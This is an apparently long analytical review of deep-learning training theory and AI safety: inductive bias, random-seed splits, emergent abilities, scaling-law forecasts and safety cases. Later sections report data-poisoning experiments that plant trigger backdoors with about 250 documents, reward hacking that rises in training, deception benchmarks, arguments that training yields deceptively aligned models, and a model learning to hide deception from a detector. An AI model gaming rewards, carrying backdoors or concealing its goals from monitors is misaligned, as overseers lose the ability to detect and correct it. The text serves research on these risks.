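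Mingard and colleagues provide the strongest experimental support. They trained the digit network a million times with SGD, from different random starts, and drew a million samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior. The 913 labellings that appeared in both sets accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few dozen labellings made up 90% of each set, and a labelling's probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other. Results were similar with other optimizers, including Adam, and with other networks trained on photographs of clothing and on film reviews.

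Agreement this close across 10³⁰ possible labellings suggests that much of the inductive bias is present before training starts. But a factor of ten is a large error when predicting which of two solutions a network will learn. If one has a posterior probability of 50%, a tenfold error could mean that only 5% of runs find it.

The test images also came from the same source as the training images. Mingard and colleagues found that some images were much harder than others and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Much of the agreement may therefore arise only because the same few digits were ambiguous for both methods.

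Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network with a fixed amount of data. The formula $nL+\lambda\ln n$ instead describes a fixed network as the data grow, so their results don't test it, though they do support a general resemblance between SGD and Bayesian sampling.

Other evidence points to real differences:

- Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences when they sampled the posterior of finite networks directly.
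- In the digit experiment, the labellings that the neural tangent kernel produced accounted for only 66% of the SGD runs and 78% of the Bayesian samples. That kernel describes gradient flow in the lazy limit, so gradient training and Bayesian sampling can differ even at infinite width.
- The posterior doesn't depend on the optimizer or the length of training, but training outcomes do. Adam and plain gradient descent can approach different margins, and in grokking a network changes its solution long after it has fitted a fixed data set.

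Some proponents therefore treat training steps like additional examples. They expect a network to move from simple solutions to more accurate and complex ones during training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated $\lambda$, then settled on a memorizing solution with a higher one.

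This result fits the prediction, but other theories predict it too. In the lazy regime, for example, networks also learn the patterns with large eigenvalues first, for reasons unrelated to Bayesian sampling. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment is better evidence because they used the theory to choose an intervention and then trained with SGD. But reweighting the examples changes the gradients directly, so a different theory might have predicted the same shift.

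### Runs that differ only in chance

If training sampled exactly from the posterior, almost all runs would usually end with the same kind of solution. With 100,000 examples, two equally accurate solutions that differ by 1 in $\lambda$ would have odds of about 100,000 to 1. For runs to split nine to one, the difference would have to be only 0.19, unless the smaller terms in the formula compensated. Frequent splits between runs are therefore a sign of path dependence, meaning that the final model depends on chance events during training.

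In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for such splits by training transformers with 80 to 250 random seeds per setting. One task was to turn statements into questions. A network that follows sentence structure changes "My unicorn that can fly does swim" into a question by moving "does" to the front, while one that follows word order might move "can". The training questions fit both rules.

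On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most seeds of the six-layer network scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Changing the other sentences in the training data changed how many networks learned the structural rule, but some learned the word-order rule even with the most favourable data.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a pretrained language model with 500 million parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights and trained it further on news text with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some of the 80 runs scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Almost none of this variation was visible in the training loss, which formed a single smooth peak across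 seeds. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs learned the format.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The models that learned did so at different times across seeds, and larger models learned earlier on average. The ability appeared at the same time as certain attention patterns suddenly formed. Copying these patterns into the preceding checkpoint recovered most of the ability, which is good evidence that the model had failed earlier because it lacked them.

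The order of the data can be enough to make training runs generalize differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), pretrained vision models started from identical weights and differed only in how the training examples were grouped into batches. In the two settings that generalized best, one or two of the five runs did much worse than the others on all three sets of unfamiliar images.

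Larger models thus seem to learn a given ability more reliably. When several rules fit the data, it is less clear that larger models all learn the same one, since Zhao and colleagues still saw both grammatical rules in their largest networks.

### How the width limit can be deterministic

In the feature-learning limit, every random draw of the initial weights leads to the same function at each moment of training. This doesn't contradict the seed studies, because the limit holds the length of training fixed, and a small initial difference can grow during a long run.

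A toy model shows how. Let $x$ measure which of two rules a network is learning, with 1 for one rule and −1 for the other, and suppose that training strengthens whichever rule is ahead:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3$$

The initial value at width $m$ is random, with an average of $b$ and a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt m$. If $b$ is zero, an infinitely wide network starts at exactly $x=0$ and stays there, but every finite network eventually moves to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The move takes a time of about $\tfrac12\ln m$, which is 3.5 at a width of 1,000 and only 6.9 at a width of a million. Wider networks therefore agree more closely at any fixed time, but networks of the same finite width still separate into two groups if training lasts long enough.

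If the architecture and the data slightly favour one rule, greater width does make the outcome reliable. With $b=0.05$, the probability that training ends at the other rule is 31% at width 100, 6% at width 1,000 and less than one in a million at width 10,000. Larger models likewise learned abilities more consistently in the seed studies. The calculation also suggests that splits should persist in large models when the rules are closely matched.

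The toy model leaves out the data order. The width limit is deterministic only for a given sequence of batches, so two infinitely wide networks that see the examples in different orders can reach different solutions. Dodge and colleagues (2020), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that data order and initial weights contributed about equally to the variation between fine-tuning runs.

The seed studies don't follow the feature-learning limit closely either. Baherwani and colleagues compared models that differ in depth as well as width. Zhao and colleagues found that greater width sometimes lowered average accuracy on a counting task because fewer seeds succeeded, which the toy model doesn't predict. But they used the same learning rate at every width, so their networks probably did not follow µP.

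Vyas and colleagues used µP, but they compared wide networks on data of the same kind as the training data, where two different rules can give identical answers. AISI lists as an open question how much generalization depends on random initialization. A direct test would train networks from many random seeds at each of several widths under µP and compare them on inputs where the candidate rules give different answers. It would also need longer runs for larger networks, since longer training gives small differences more time to develop.

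## Does a predictable loss make a model's behaviour predictable?

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, but developers mostly want to know what the model can do and how it will behave. On many tasks, performance improves smoothly as the loss falls, at least once models do better than chance. On others, it jumps, stalls or gets worse. A rare behaviour can also change completely with almost no effect on the loss.

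### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model has to get every one right. If each step independently succeeds with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^{50}$.

| Success on one step | Success on all 50 steps | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 14 |
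| 0.99 | 60% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 |

If a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises success on the whole task from about 0.5% to 60%. Someone who scored only completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden rise, even though the model had been improving steadily.

The last column is $\ln 0.5/\ln p$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can let a model finish much longer tasks. In its experiments, however, accuracy per step changed over a long task, and models may also correct their own mistakes, so the real success rate can be lower or higher than $p^{50}$.

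### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was modular arithmetic. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), small models seemed unable to do it at all, and accuracy suddenly began to rise at about 10²² training operations.

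In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps might be an artifact of the scoring. Accuracy on an arithmetic problem gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it behaves like the 50-step task. When they scored the same abilities with smooth measures, such as the probability of each correct token, the jumps became gradual trends.

This explains some of the reported cases, but later work found jumps that a smooth measure doesn't remove. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition and tested them on longer sums than those in the training data. The most common result across seeds jumped at a certain model size, while the average rose more gradually. The runs still fell into two clusters when they replaced accuracy with a continuous error measure based on the loss. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the probability of the correct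 token, which is also a smooth measure, stayed very small for much of training and then rose sharply between two checkpoints.

A task can also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without enough layers, whatever the metric. In the addition experiments, successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers. But most seeds succeeded only at larger sizes, so performance in a single series of models can jump at a size well above the minimum.

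By 2026, it had become much harder to defend either the claim that all emergence is a mirage or the claim that each ability appears at a fixed scale. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps in ability are. In one of its examples, models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. A jump can therefore come from a better way of using a model rather than from its size.

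Forecasting a jump in ability seems most feasible when researchers know which mechanism has to form first. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The earlier a model formed an attention head that attends to the preceding token, the earlier it learned to continue repeated sequences (rank correlation 0.977). This gave warning about 15% of a training run in advance. The study is a single-author preprint, and the ability it tested is unusually well understood.

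By contrast, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) had no such mechanism on which to base its prediction. It preregistered the model tiers at which restraint in giving advice should emerge, and the prediction failed in all four closed model families tested.

### How well can researchers forecast task scores?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved abruptly.

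The trend also depended on details of the experiment. At the same loss, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another, but the order could reverse when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on a different text. One question-answering task scaled erratically in one study and cleanly in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues re-analysed two existing projects, so 39% is not an estimate for tasks in general.

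Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that accuracy $Q$ on twelve popular benchmarks, adjusted for guessing, followed

$$-\ln Q = \frac{k}{C^{b}}$$

where $C$ is training compute, and $k$ and $b$ are constants for each benchmark. The 50-step task fits this formula too. If $-\ln p$ for one step follows a power law in compute, then $-\ln p^{50}$ follows the same law with a coefficient 50 times as large. The formula can therefore describe a curve that looks like a jump.

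Predictions for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit were off by 2 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on school mathematics. However, the fit used only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it describes how an ability grows once it is visible but can't predict when it will appear. The formula also assumes that accuracy reaches 100% at infinite compute. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower maximum accuracy, because some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers.

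Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a neural network on public records of language-model training to predict how scores develop. From the first fifth of a new run, it predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard curve that maps loss to accuracy had an error of 3.56 points, even though it was given the true future loss. The network also predicted better when it was given the probabilities of individual tokens rather than only their average, so the average loss leaves out information about what a model can do.

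Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the relation between a model's losses on different texts and tasks depends mainly on its pretraining data, and hardly on its size or architecture. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they trained on the same data. They also argue that poor tuning of small models accounts for much of the trouble with scaling laws. In their experiments, a scaling law for the loss became accurate only after they had tried 256 settings at each model size.

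The assumption that loss predicts behaviour is useful on average but can't hold strictly. In Zhao and colleagues' seed study, runs with nearly the same training loss differed in whether they learned the multiple-choice format. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models with almost identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

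Forecasts are even weaker for reinforcement learning. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well language models and standard curve-fitting methods could predict 682 real training runs from the first 20% of each. Compared with repeating the last observed value, the best forecaster cut the error by 66% on loss curves but only 43% on reward curves. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

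### How many documents does it take to plant a behaviour?

In a data-poisoning attack, an attacker adds documents to the training text to give the model a hidden behaviour, often a backdoor, which appears only after a secret trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to attack because they train on so much text.

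Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

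| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the number stays constant, the necessary share approaches zero as the data grow. It would be about 0.000003% for DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. This extrapolates to 57 times as much data as in the largest experiment, but a constant number makes sense if a model needs a roughly fixed number of examples to learn a rare skill, as one explanation of scaling laws assumes.

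Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained Pythia model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In both experiments, the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. All these behaviours are simple, and teaching a subtler one, such as pursuing a hidden goal, might not take a constant number of documents.

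### Do errors become more systematic or more erratic?

A model can fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different mistakes on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving a model the same question at least 30 times. The error of its average answer is the bias, and the spread around that average is the variance. They define error-incoherence as

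$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

This variance is between attempts by one trained model, unlike the variance between random seeds in the width experiments.

Errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted. This held for several commercial models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk. The effect of size was less uniform. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a simple function. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance.

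They conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. As they acknowledge, this doesn't follow if the training objective itself is wrong, because the resulting bias need not shrink as models grow. As a made-up example, suppose squared bias and variance both start at 0.1 and fall in proportion to model size raised to the powers −0.5 and −0.3, respectively. The right-hand column adds a constant 0.002 to the squared bias to represent a mistake in the objective.

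| Increase in size | Incoherence, correct objective | Incoherence, slightly wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 100 times | 72% | 68% |
| 10,000 times | 86% | 68% |
| 1,000,000 times | 94% | 43% |
| Infinite | 100% | 0% |

The two cases have opposite limits but would be hard to tell apart over a hundredfold range of model sizes. The constant has the same role as the irreducible loss in a scaling law and is just as hard to estimate from small models. Most of the tasks in the study had known correct answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about how large such a constant would be for a badly specified goal.

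### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more text, but after fine-tuning, the one trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

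These checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in their final learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Beyond some point, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of more pretraining.

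They prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength $s$ lowers the loss by $s^2$, but it also gives noise another direction in which to do harm. With noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in each weight and $d$ dimensions, the loss after adding noise changes by at least

$$2d\gamma^2 s - s^2$$

This is positive when $s$ is smaller than $2d\gamma^2$. Later patterns are weaker, so longer pretraining eventually makes the disturbed network worse if any patterns that weak remain to be learned.

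The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the effect began at 2,500 in the smaller model. If the effect depends only on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point at about 17.5 trillion tokens, but the experiments didn't test that. Fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate can avoid some of the damage, though the model may then learn less of what the developers want to teach it.

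### Reward hacking and deception

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. Recent results conflict on whether larger models do it less, partly because the studies used different rewards.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a weak model as the grader. At the first checkpoint, about 39% of the points the grader newly awarded were undeserved, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used models that handle both images and text, found by contrast that hacking became less common with size and with a better reward. The best combination, at 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

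A remedy that works on small models may fail on large ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied training that pushes models to answer consistently. This training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. With 70 billion parameters, it reduced hacking in none of the ten runs, and hacking rose by 23 percentage points on average. Because there were so few runs at the larger size, the reversal needs to be replicated.

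Larger reward models aren't reliably harder to fool either. In *HARVE* (2026), a reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most types of attack than several with 3 to 8 billion. These models came from different families, so differences in training could explain the result.

The evidence on deception comes from commercial products, not from a controlled series of model sizes. *DecepEval* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 behaved much alike despite belonging to different capability tiers. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived much less than both Claude models under neutral conditions, but more than both when the test gave the models an incentive to deceive. A trend fitted to one condition could therefore rank models wrongly in the other.

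It may still be possible to forecast a particular kind of hacking from smaller runs. *SimHack* (2026) learns from reference runs how reward hacking develops, then predicts, before a new run starts, when hacking will begin in it. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates, but the paper recommends the method for comparing the risk of different training recipes, not as an exact substitute for training.

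### Rare behaviour and the average loss

Suppose that one token in a million belongs to some rare situation, and that two models make identical predictions everywhere else. However differently they behave in that situation, their average losses can differ by at most a millionth of the largest difference on a rare token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has a loss of $\ln 150{,}000$, or about 11.9. If neither model does worse than this on the rare tokens, then

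$$|L_1-L_2| \le 10^{-6}\times 11.9 \approx 0.000012$$

Under the refitted scaling law, training a model like Chinchilla with 0.04% more compute would lower its loss by the same amount. A model can do worse than an even guess, since the loss has no upper limit. But even if one of the models gave the right token a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ every time, their average losses would differ by no more than 0.00005.

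The poisoned documents are a real case of this size. They made up 1.6 of every million tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter models, enough to install a behaviour that took over the model's output whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoor need not change the loss on ordinary test text, which doesn't contain the trigger. The bound depends on how common a situation is in the text used to measure the loss, so a situation that never occurs there contributes nothing.

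Testing the model's answers directly has a similar problem. If a behaviour occurs in one query in a million, a test with 1,000 queries will miss it 99.9% of the time, and a test needs about 3 million queries to have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. A service that handles a billion queries would produce the behaviour about a thousand times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from fewer tests. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour, which can be informative even when none of the sampled answers do. The highest probability found grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast risks, such as help with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method extrapolates to more queries for a given model, not to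 larger models. It also requires test queries that resemble those in real use, so it would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

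## What can limiting results contribute to a case that a training run is safe?

Since tests can miss a rare but dangerous behaviour, a developer may also want an argument that training is unlikely to produce it. Safety-critical industries collect such arguments in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A limiting result might help by predicting which goals training produces, by proving that a method is safe once it converges, or by identifying a few quantities to monitor during a run. Whether it applies to a real run depends on four questions:

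1. Do the same quantities grow in the result as in the run?
2. Does the result hold for as long as the run lasts?
3. Does it cover the behaviour that matters for safety?
4. Does it include the training method that developers actually use?

The theorem that width and depth limits commute during training covers only linear networks trained for a fixed number of steps, so it supports no claim about the goals of a transformer after hundreds of thousands of steps.

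### Predicting which goals training produces

A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training because good behaviour protects that goal from being trained away. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that training is likely to produce such a model by default. The model acts the same in training as one with the intended goal, so neither the loss nor the reward can distinguish them, and which of the two training produces depends on inductive bias.

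Hubinger's argument uses its own limit, in which developers keep adding situations where a wrong goal leads to mistakes, until a model can do well only if it fully understands what they want. In one experiment, an agent in a video game learned to move right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin corrects that mistake, and Hubinger assumes that developers have corrected all such mistakes.

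Three kinds of model could then perform perfectly: one with the intended goal built in, one that aims to find out what the developers want and do it, and one that is deceptively aligned. Hubinger compares them under both high and low path dependence because the evidence on path dependence is mixed.

If path dependence is high, training takes whichever route improves performance fastest. The model starts with rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as moving right. To build in the intended goal, training would have to perfect these substitutes before the model learned how training works. Hubinger considers this order unlikely, because further corrections to the goal improve performance less and less, while better knowledge of the world still improves it a lot. Training could instead replace the substitutes with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what the developers want. But many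 possible pointers are slightly wrong, such as one to whatever a certain person types, and each lowers performance until training corrects it.

The remaining route is for training to make an existing goal long-term. If a model's goal is to get as many coins as possible over all time, and it has learned how training works, then doing whatever training rewards now serves that goal. This one change leads the model to use everything it has learned about the training objective. Its performance then no longer depends on what the goal is, so there is almost no gradient to correct the goal.

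If path dependence is low, every run ends with the kind of solution that training generally favours. Hubinger considers two biases, one towards algorithms that take little information to specify in the weights and one towards algorithms that need little computation to run. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ in complexity mainly because of their goals. A complicated intended goal takes a lot of information to specify, while a deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal.

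Selecting for speed favours aligned models, because a deceptive model also has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that this will help much. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the worst test loss, which suggests that developers who select for speed would give up performance.

One weakness in the comparison of complexity is that a deceptive model also has to find the training objective in its knowledge of the world and direct its behaviour towards it. Hubinger answers that the model can work this out while running, so the weights need not contain it. But if general planning ability is enough to find the objective, a model that aims to do what the developers want could use the same ability. The deceptive model's advantage in simplicity is then only the difference in complexity between that aim and an arbitrary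 long-term goal, and that difference could be small or even negative.

The size of the bias matters too. Hubinger measures it in bits, each of which halves the odds of a non-deceptive model. With 10 bits, the odds would be about one in a thousand, and a modest change in training might overcome the bias. With 10,000 bits, the odds would be about one in $10^{3010}$. Hubinger says the true number is unclear.

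Existing experiments are too coarse to detect a small bias. For example, Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and Bayesian sampling agreed only to within about a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. In singular learning theory, with 100,000 examples, a difference of 0.6 in the local learning coefficient favors one of two equally accurate solutions by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1. Estimates of the coefficient for large networks are far less precise than that.

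### Does the number of possible goals matter?

Hubinger also offers a counting argument. There is essentially one way for a model to have the intended goal built in and there are several ways for it to point to that goal, but a deceptive model could have almost any long-term goal. In a 2023 report on this kind of deception, which he calls scheming, Joe Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version of the argument. He argued that scheming deserves substantial probability because many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme and we know little about what training favours. He estimated the probability at about 25% for goal-directed models that are capable of scheming and trained by ordinary methods.

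Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. In Mingard and colleagues' digit experiment, for example, the trained networks usually made at most three errors on the test images. If every labelling of those images were equally likely, the chance of doing that well would be about 10⁻²⁵.

Hubinger and others answered that one should count settings of the weights, or programs, rather than the functions they compute. Because of simplicity bias, this count correctly predicts generalization. This answers the objection well, but it also means that a large number of possible deceptive goals is not enough to make deception likely. Suppose there are 1,000 deceptive goals and one aligned goal, and each deceptive goal takes 14 more bits to specify than the aligned one. Each deceptive goal then occupies 1/16,384 as much of the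 space of weights as the aligned goal, and all of them together occupy about a sixteenth as much. If each took 14 fewer bits, together they would occupy about 16 million times as much.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, reaches a far lower estimate than Hubinger or Carlsmith. The case for deception depends on the model having several properties, starting with goal-directed behaviour. Wheaton expects developers to pretrain models on text and then train them to follow directions within ethical limits. This order weakens the high-path-dependence argument, because a pretrained model may already have a good concept of what people want, which would make the pointer easier to learn. Hubinger also guesses that pretraining alone won't produce deception, since predicting text is a simple objective, but is more worried about later training on complicated goals such as human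 approval.

| Argument | Claim about inductive bias on which it depends |
|---|---|
| Hubinger, high path dependence | Making an existing goal long-term is an easier change than pointing to the intended one |
| Hubinger, low path dependence | Training favours goals that take little information to specify, and deceptive models can have the simplest |
| Carlsmith | While the bias is poorly understood, the variety of scheming goals counts for something |
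| Belrose and Pope | Counting goals says nothing until we know how likely training is to reach each one |
| Replies to Belrose and Pope | The share of weight space is the right measure, and deceptive models have a large share |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for goals in a large language model. The arguments are good reasons to take deception seriously, but they can't support a precise probability, high or low.

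### Proving that a method is safe if it converges

Another strategy is to design training so that its end point is safe whatever the inductive bias. In debate, AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge who may know much less than they do, and training rewards the more convincing side. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version, prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. According to AISI, such protocols show that a property such as honesty will hold in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of cases.

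The theorem describes an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. AISI notes, citing Buhl and colleagues (2025), that the guarantee holds only if training converges well enough. In their sketch of a safety case based on debate, Buhl and colleagues therefore also need to show that the model has become good at debate, that it stays honest after deployment, and that its users can tolerate some errors.

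A simple calculation shows how incomplete training adds to the error rate. Suppose that replacing a dishonest answer with an honest one would raise a model's expected reward by at least $m$. If training stops when the model could still gain up to $\delta$ on average by changing its strategy, the share of dishonest answers is at most

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\delta}{m}$$

With $m=0.1$ and $\delta=0.001$, up to 1% of answers may be dishonest. The bound is useful only if developers know $\delta$, which they can't determine from a flat reward curve.

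Two competing models need not settle at all. Let one player adjust $x$ to lower the product $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to raise it. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$, but under gradient flow

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x$$

and the two circle around it forever. Ordinary gradient steps do worse, since each one multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the players are about 145 times further away after 1,000 steps. Real debate training would use different updates, some of which avoid this problem, but the existence of a safe equilibrium doesn't show that training reaches it. AISI asks whether learning theory could supply a critical learning rate that guarantees convergence in debate, and whether it could detect that a model has reached a local minimum.

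Poor exploration can make a run look as if it has converged to an equilibrium when a better strategy exists, because training compares only the strategies that the models try. If the argument that exposes a false claim is too rare to come up during the run, the dishonest side keeps winning and neither model's reward changes. A model might also deliberately avoid certain arguments, and running more debates would not help much then. Even with perfect exploration, reinforcement learning can take an extremely long time to converge.

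The remaining error rate limits how useful the guarantee is. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions will make about ten dishonest ones. The theorem bounds only how many errors there are, not which decisions they affect. If they were random, a developer might catch them by having several models check each decision. But if one decision in a thousand is important enough to cause a disaster, a model could be dishonest in every one of those and still satisfy the guarantee.

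Continuing to train a system during deployment helps when the questions it receives change. But AISI points out that this bounds only the average error, so it can't rule out a single harmful error. In its agenda, AISI calls for ways to restrict what a system can do when the guarantee fails.

### Steering a run by a few measurements

In its agenda, AISI also asks whether a few aggregate variables could describe a training run, as pressure and temperature describe a gas. Candidates include the spectrum of the weight matrices, the effective dimension of the model's internal signals and the local learning coefficient. Researchers would then look for equations for how these variables change, map the kinds of solution that a run can approach, and predict whether the run will recover from a disturbance such as corrupted data. This could let developers intervene before a harmful tendency develops.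 A few interventions at critical moments might be enough, or the run might need constant correction.

The central flow is a small example of such an equation, because it predicts the average path of full-batch training without following each oscillation. But AISI wants to predict much more than the path of the weights. It asks for a measurable indicator of a concealed goal in reinforcement learning, and scaling laws that forecast the model size at which the indicator rises sharply. AISI knows of no earlier work on this question.

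Research of this kind now has some funding. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, which had received more than 800 applications and has £27 million in total funding. The projects range from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. In one of the three that AISI describes in detail, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing Energy Conserving Descent, an optimizer designed to follow a known probability distribution, which should make it easier to predict where training ends up.

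They will also study whether it can steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". This wording implies, as Hubinger assumes, that aligned solutions are more complex. If the known distribution describes only the long run, developers would also need to know how long a large model takes to approach it.

Proponents of the safety programme based on singular learning theory think that patterns in the data shape the loss around each solution, which in turn shapes the stages of training and the algorithms the model learns. If they could work backwards along this chain, they could choose data to produce a desired algorithm, as Wang and Murfet did in the bracket task. They don't claim that this would be enough for safety, and extending the method from brackets to a model's goals would be an enormous step.

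An aggregate measurement can also miss an important change. Suppose a model's learning coefficient is about a million and the estimate has an error of 0.1%, or 1,000. The estimate would not reveal a new mechanism that changed the coefficient by 50. But with 100,000 examples, a difference of 50 changes the theoretical odds between two equally accurate solutions by a factor of 10²⁵⁰. Measuring each part of the network separately might help, if researchers know which part to look at.

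Another danger is that developers train against the measurement. If a deceptive model is penalized whenever a tool detects deception, Hubinger expects it would mostly learn to hide the deception better. He considers measurements early in training more promising, because a model that hasn't yet formed a deceptive goal has no reason to hide anything.

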